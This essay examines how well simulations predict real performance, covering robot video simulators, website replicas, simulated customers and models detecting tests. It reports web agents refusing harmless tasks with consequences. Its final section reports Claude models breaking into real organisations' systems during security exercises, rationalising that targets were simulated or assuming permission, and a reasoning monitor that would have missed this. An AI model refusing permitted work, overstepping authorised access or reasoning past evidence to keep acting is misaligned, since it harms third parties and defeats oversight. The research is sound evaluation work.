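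Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, trained the company's Veo 2 video model further on recordings of robots, so that it accepts planned arm movements as input and its pictures change with what the robot does. A test then works roughly as follows:

1. The robot's control model receives an instruction and one real picture from each of four cameras.
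2. It outputs about a second of movements for the robot's two arms.
3. Veo generates what all four cameras would show during those movements.
4. The control model receives the new pictures and chooses its next movements, and so on for eight seconds.
5. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

The team compared eight versions of the control model in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting grapes into a certain compartment of a box. They also ran more than 1,600 trials on the real robot in the whole study. Veo ranked the eight versions in nearly the right order, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were consistently too low. Developers could use this simulator to choose the better of two versions, but not to find out whether that version is reliable enough to sell.

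These scenes resembled the ones in the training data. For a harder test, the team used an image editor to add unfamiliar things to the first picture, then set up the same scenes with real objects. Veo predicted that an extra soft toy on the table would barely affect the best version of the control model, that a coloured cloth under the objects would affect it more, and that having to handle an unfamiliar object would affect it most. Tests on the real robot confirmed this, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates, though that figure comes from only a handful of conditions. Veo was worse at distinguishing between versions when all of them did badly, as they did with unfamiliar objects.

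The generated videos also showed why the robot failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the arm reached for a banana, a more familiar object. In another edited scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly while a person's hand was near it, and the gripper touched the hand. When the team recreated this scene with props, the real robot did the same, so the video had revealed a real hazard without putting anyone at risk.

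Veo is weakest at simulating contact. The team reports difficulty with small objects and with tasks that involve a lot of touching, and shows one video in which a new object suddenly appears while the gripper is handling another. A robot with a good grip on an object could lose it in the next generated frame, which may partly explain why the predicted success rates are too low. Veo also takes commanded arm positions as its input, but a real arm may not reach them. A stuck lid can stop the arm short, for example, and Veo can show this only if it has learned it from examples. Veo also outputs only video, so it can't supply touch data to a robot that uses it.

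Jakobi listed the three things his simulator was supposed to get right, but nobody can write such a list for Veo because nobody chose what it learned. To find out which features of Veo's simulation a robot can safely rely on, researchers have to run the real robot as well, as the DeepMind team did, and the answer may not hold for the next task.

### Copied websites and live ones

Etzioni recommended software environments partly because they were already real and researchers didn't have to build them. Thirty years later, researchers who study web agents often build copies of websites anyway, because an agent that practises on a live shop may place real orders, and the shop may look different next week.

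*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of website copy used to test agents. One is a set of saved pages, usually only those that somebody visited while recording the task, so an agent that tries another route finds nothing. The other is a working replica, with its own accounts and database, which an agent can explore freely. But modern websites take so much effort to replicate that tests that use replicas cover only a few sites.

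Xue and colleagues built a test of 300 tasks on 136 live websites and had people judge the results. The best agent, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61 per cent of the tasks, and four of the six agents completed about 30 per cent. Some developers had previously reported nearly 90 per cent on another test, WebVoyager. WebVoyager also uses live websites, so copied pages don't explain the difference. It is a less faithful test of using websites because more of its tasks can be completed with little browsing. A crude program that typed a query into Google and opened one result could complete 51 per cent of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks, but only 22 per cent of a sample of the new ones. WebVoyager's automatic grader also accepted answers that agents had made up.

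Adding one missing feature to a replica and changing nothing else is a cleaner way to learn what the replica lacks. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) did this with network and website failures. Replicas usually run on a stable network and never break down, so the researchers put a program between the agent and the website that made some pages load very slowly or return an error. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by agents that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

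| Test | No added faults | Network errors | Server errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (replicas) | 12.4 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| REAL (replicas) | 17.0 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| WebVoyager (live sites) | 42 | 2 | 30 |

A person who gets an error page normally reloads it. The agents often declared the task impossible instead, and on WebArena they stopped after about 3 steps rather than 13. They had been relying on pages that always load. Adding an instruction to refresh the page raised WebArena's figures to 7.1 and 9.0 per cent and almost fully restored the results on WebVoyager, but it did not help with network errors on REAL. Real websites presumably fail much less often than these did, so the drops overstate what an average user would lose. Newer models may also handle errors better. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can score reasonably on a replica without a skill as basic as reloading a failed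 page.

Live websites also respond differently to different visitors. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as booking an appointment or applying for a job, across 144 live platforms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 33.3 per cent. It scored far higher on replica websites, but the tasks there were different, so the gap can't all be due to using replicas instead of live sites.

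Some failures came from defences against automated visitors, which many live sites have and the replicas lack. The agents typed unnaturally and did not move the mouse as a person does, and some spent much of their time retrying at a page that would not let them through. The way an agent moves the mouse can determine whether it gets into a live site at all, but makes no difference on a replica without such defences. A program without a body is therefore at a disadvantage on live sites that the replicas do not measure.

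Many of the failed runs reached the last page and stopped without pressing "Submit" or "Place order", which Zhang and colleagues call "hesitation". Some models also refused harmless tasks because the tasks had consequences. An order on a replica site has no consequences, so a test there may not reveal this caution.

Even this test was only partly live, because the researchers blocked the final request before it reached the website to avoid real purchases. Agents therefore never received the site's reply to that request, so they couldn't correct a form that the site would have rejected.

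Tests on live websites don't stay the same. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection published in 2023, and found that 47 per cent no longer worked or had an outdated solution. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier check in which 12 per cent of a sample from the same collection had expired within a year. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) adds that nobody knows how much the published WebVoyager scores vary from one run to the next. Scores also depend on the software around the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used newer models on Xue and colleagues' test, but the highest score it lists is 42.3 per cent, well below Operator's earlier 61 per cent. A replica is the same for every agent, so it is still better for testing whether a small change to an agent helped.

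### Simulated users

Testing customer-service agents with real people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second language model to play the customer. In τ-bench, the best-known test of this kind, the agent works for an airline or a shop. The second model receives a short description of the customer's goal, such as changing a flight, and exchanges messages with the agent. A program then checks whether the company's database ended up in the right state.

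Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, repeated all 165 tasks with 451 people playing the customer and compared them with 31 simulated customers, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most of the customers simulated by general-purpose models, and reached 77.8 per cent with the most helpful of them.

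The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to give their name, e-mail address and order number in the first message, so an agent that was bad at asking for missing details could still do well. A person might write only that they needed help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, it was polite about half the time, compared with 15 per cent for people. Only 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. When the agent made a mistake, the simulated customers were more likely to suggest another approach, whereas people complained.

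*UserProxyBench* (2026) found the same fault by checking the simulated customer separately from the agent. In one conversation, the customer gave a phone number before the agent had asked for it, which removed a step the task was meant to test. The agent's score doesn't reveal this, because the database ends up correct either way.

Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between a language model's general ability and how closely it resembled people. Four models specially trained to imitate users or people resembled them no more closely, and agents did worse with these models than with people, probably because the models couldn't follow the instructions for the role. In a small trial, the team told another model how real customers differ from simulated ones. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell.

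There are two reasons to be careful with the 63.6 per cent. First, the people were also playing a part. Somebody paid to ask for a refund has less reason to be angry than somebody who has lost the money, so the real gap could be larger. Second, the people often disagreed with the automatic check. They judged the agent successful in 71 per cent of the conversations that the check had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those it had passed.

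The model that plays the customer also affects the result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the customer model. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67 to 76 per cent. A developer could move an agent several places up a ranking by choosing a customer model that produces higher scores.

They also tested 18 of the tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had picked three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks on which the agent always failed with a simulated customer to tasks on which it always succeeded, so its average success rate with simulated customers was 50 per cent by design. With people in the United States the average was 45 per cent, but the success rates at each level differed by an average of 15 points. On the tasks where the agent had always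 failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 31 per cent of the time with people. On those where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with a simulated customer, it succeeded 39 per cent of the time with people.

The first of these differences may be partly luck. The researchers classed a task as hardest when all five simulated attempts at it had failed, so a few successes in further attempts would not be surprising. This can't easily explain the second difference, which is in the opposite direction, but a single unusual task could, since each level had only three tasks.

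The differences between groups are more worrying. Among participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 51 per cent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52 and 33 per cent, although there were only 22 AAVE speakers in that age group. The simulated customers also predicted results less accurately for AAVE speakers. A test in which every customer writes in much the same polite style can't show that an agent serves some customers worse than others.

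Simulated users can still be good enough for some comparisons. *MirrorBench* (2026) describes a study, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users with detailed profiles ranked assistants for mathematics tutoring and document writing in much the same order as people did. One possible reason is that a student who wants help with an equation has less to hold back than a customer with a complaint.

### Agents that judge whether they are in a test

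The sliding robots and the web agents that gave up at the first error relied on features of their tests, but showed no sign of recognising that they were being tested. Recent language models can often recognise a test, so simulation results can mislead in another way. An agent might behave well because it has worked out that somebody is checking, or badly because it has concluded that nothing it does is real.

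In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in real use, and asked each of the 12 models a few questions about each record, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone. A record scored higher the more answers pointed to a test.

The result is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. A model that guessed would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. The 12 models got between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Newer models from each of the three large companies did better than older ones.

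This number is a rough measure of fidelity. If tests covered the same tasks as real use and gave agents exactly the same percepts, no model could do better than 0.5. A result of 0.89 means the tests differ from real use in ways a model can detect. But some of those differences have little to do with bad simulation. Many of the tests were short exam questions and many of the real records were long programming sessions, so a model could often tell them apart just by recognising an exam question. The writing style of the model in the record also affected the scores. Every judge rated records from Claude models as more like real use than records from GPT or Gemini models.

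Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so they measured whether a model can recognise a test when prompted, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted or acts on the answer.

An agent can also act on real systems after being told it is in a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four such incidents from 2026, all during security exercises that an outside partner had built. The instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. After the first discoveries, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as serious.

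This time the environment was perfectly faithful because it was the real internet, but the description of it was wrong. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), covered three of the incidents and attributed the models' attacks on real targets to their belief that the targets were simulated. By September Anthropic no longer thought this was the whole explanation, and the three models it had studied closely had behaved quite differently.

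Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence against this. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made it more likely to admit that it might do harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence left no room for doubt. Fresh copies of the model, shown single pieces of the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The original model could evidently understand the signs, but seems to have interpreted them in the way that let it continue.

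An internal research model spent a long time checking whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica. When it later realised its mistake, it stopped at once. That may have been luck, because it carried on in most of the reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. This false belief about permission mattered more than any belief about simulation, since the model attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

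These experiments are better evidence than the models' own explanations, because they changed one thing at a time and observed what the model did next. Relying on the explanations is risky. One of Anthropic's new automatic monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

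Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. Anthropic is cautious about the lower figure. The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.
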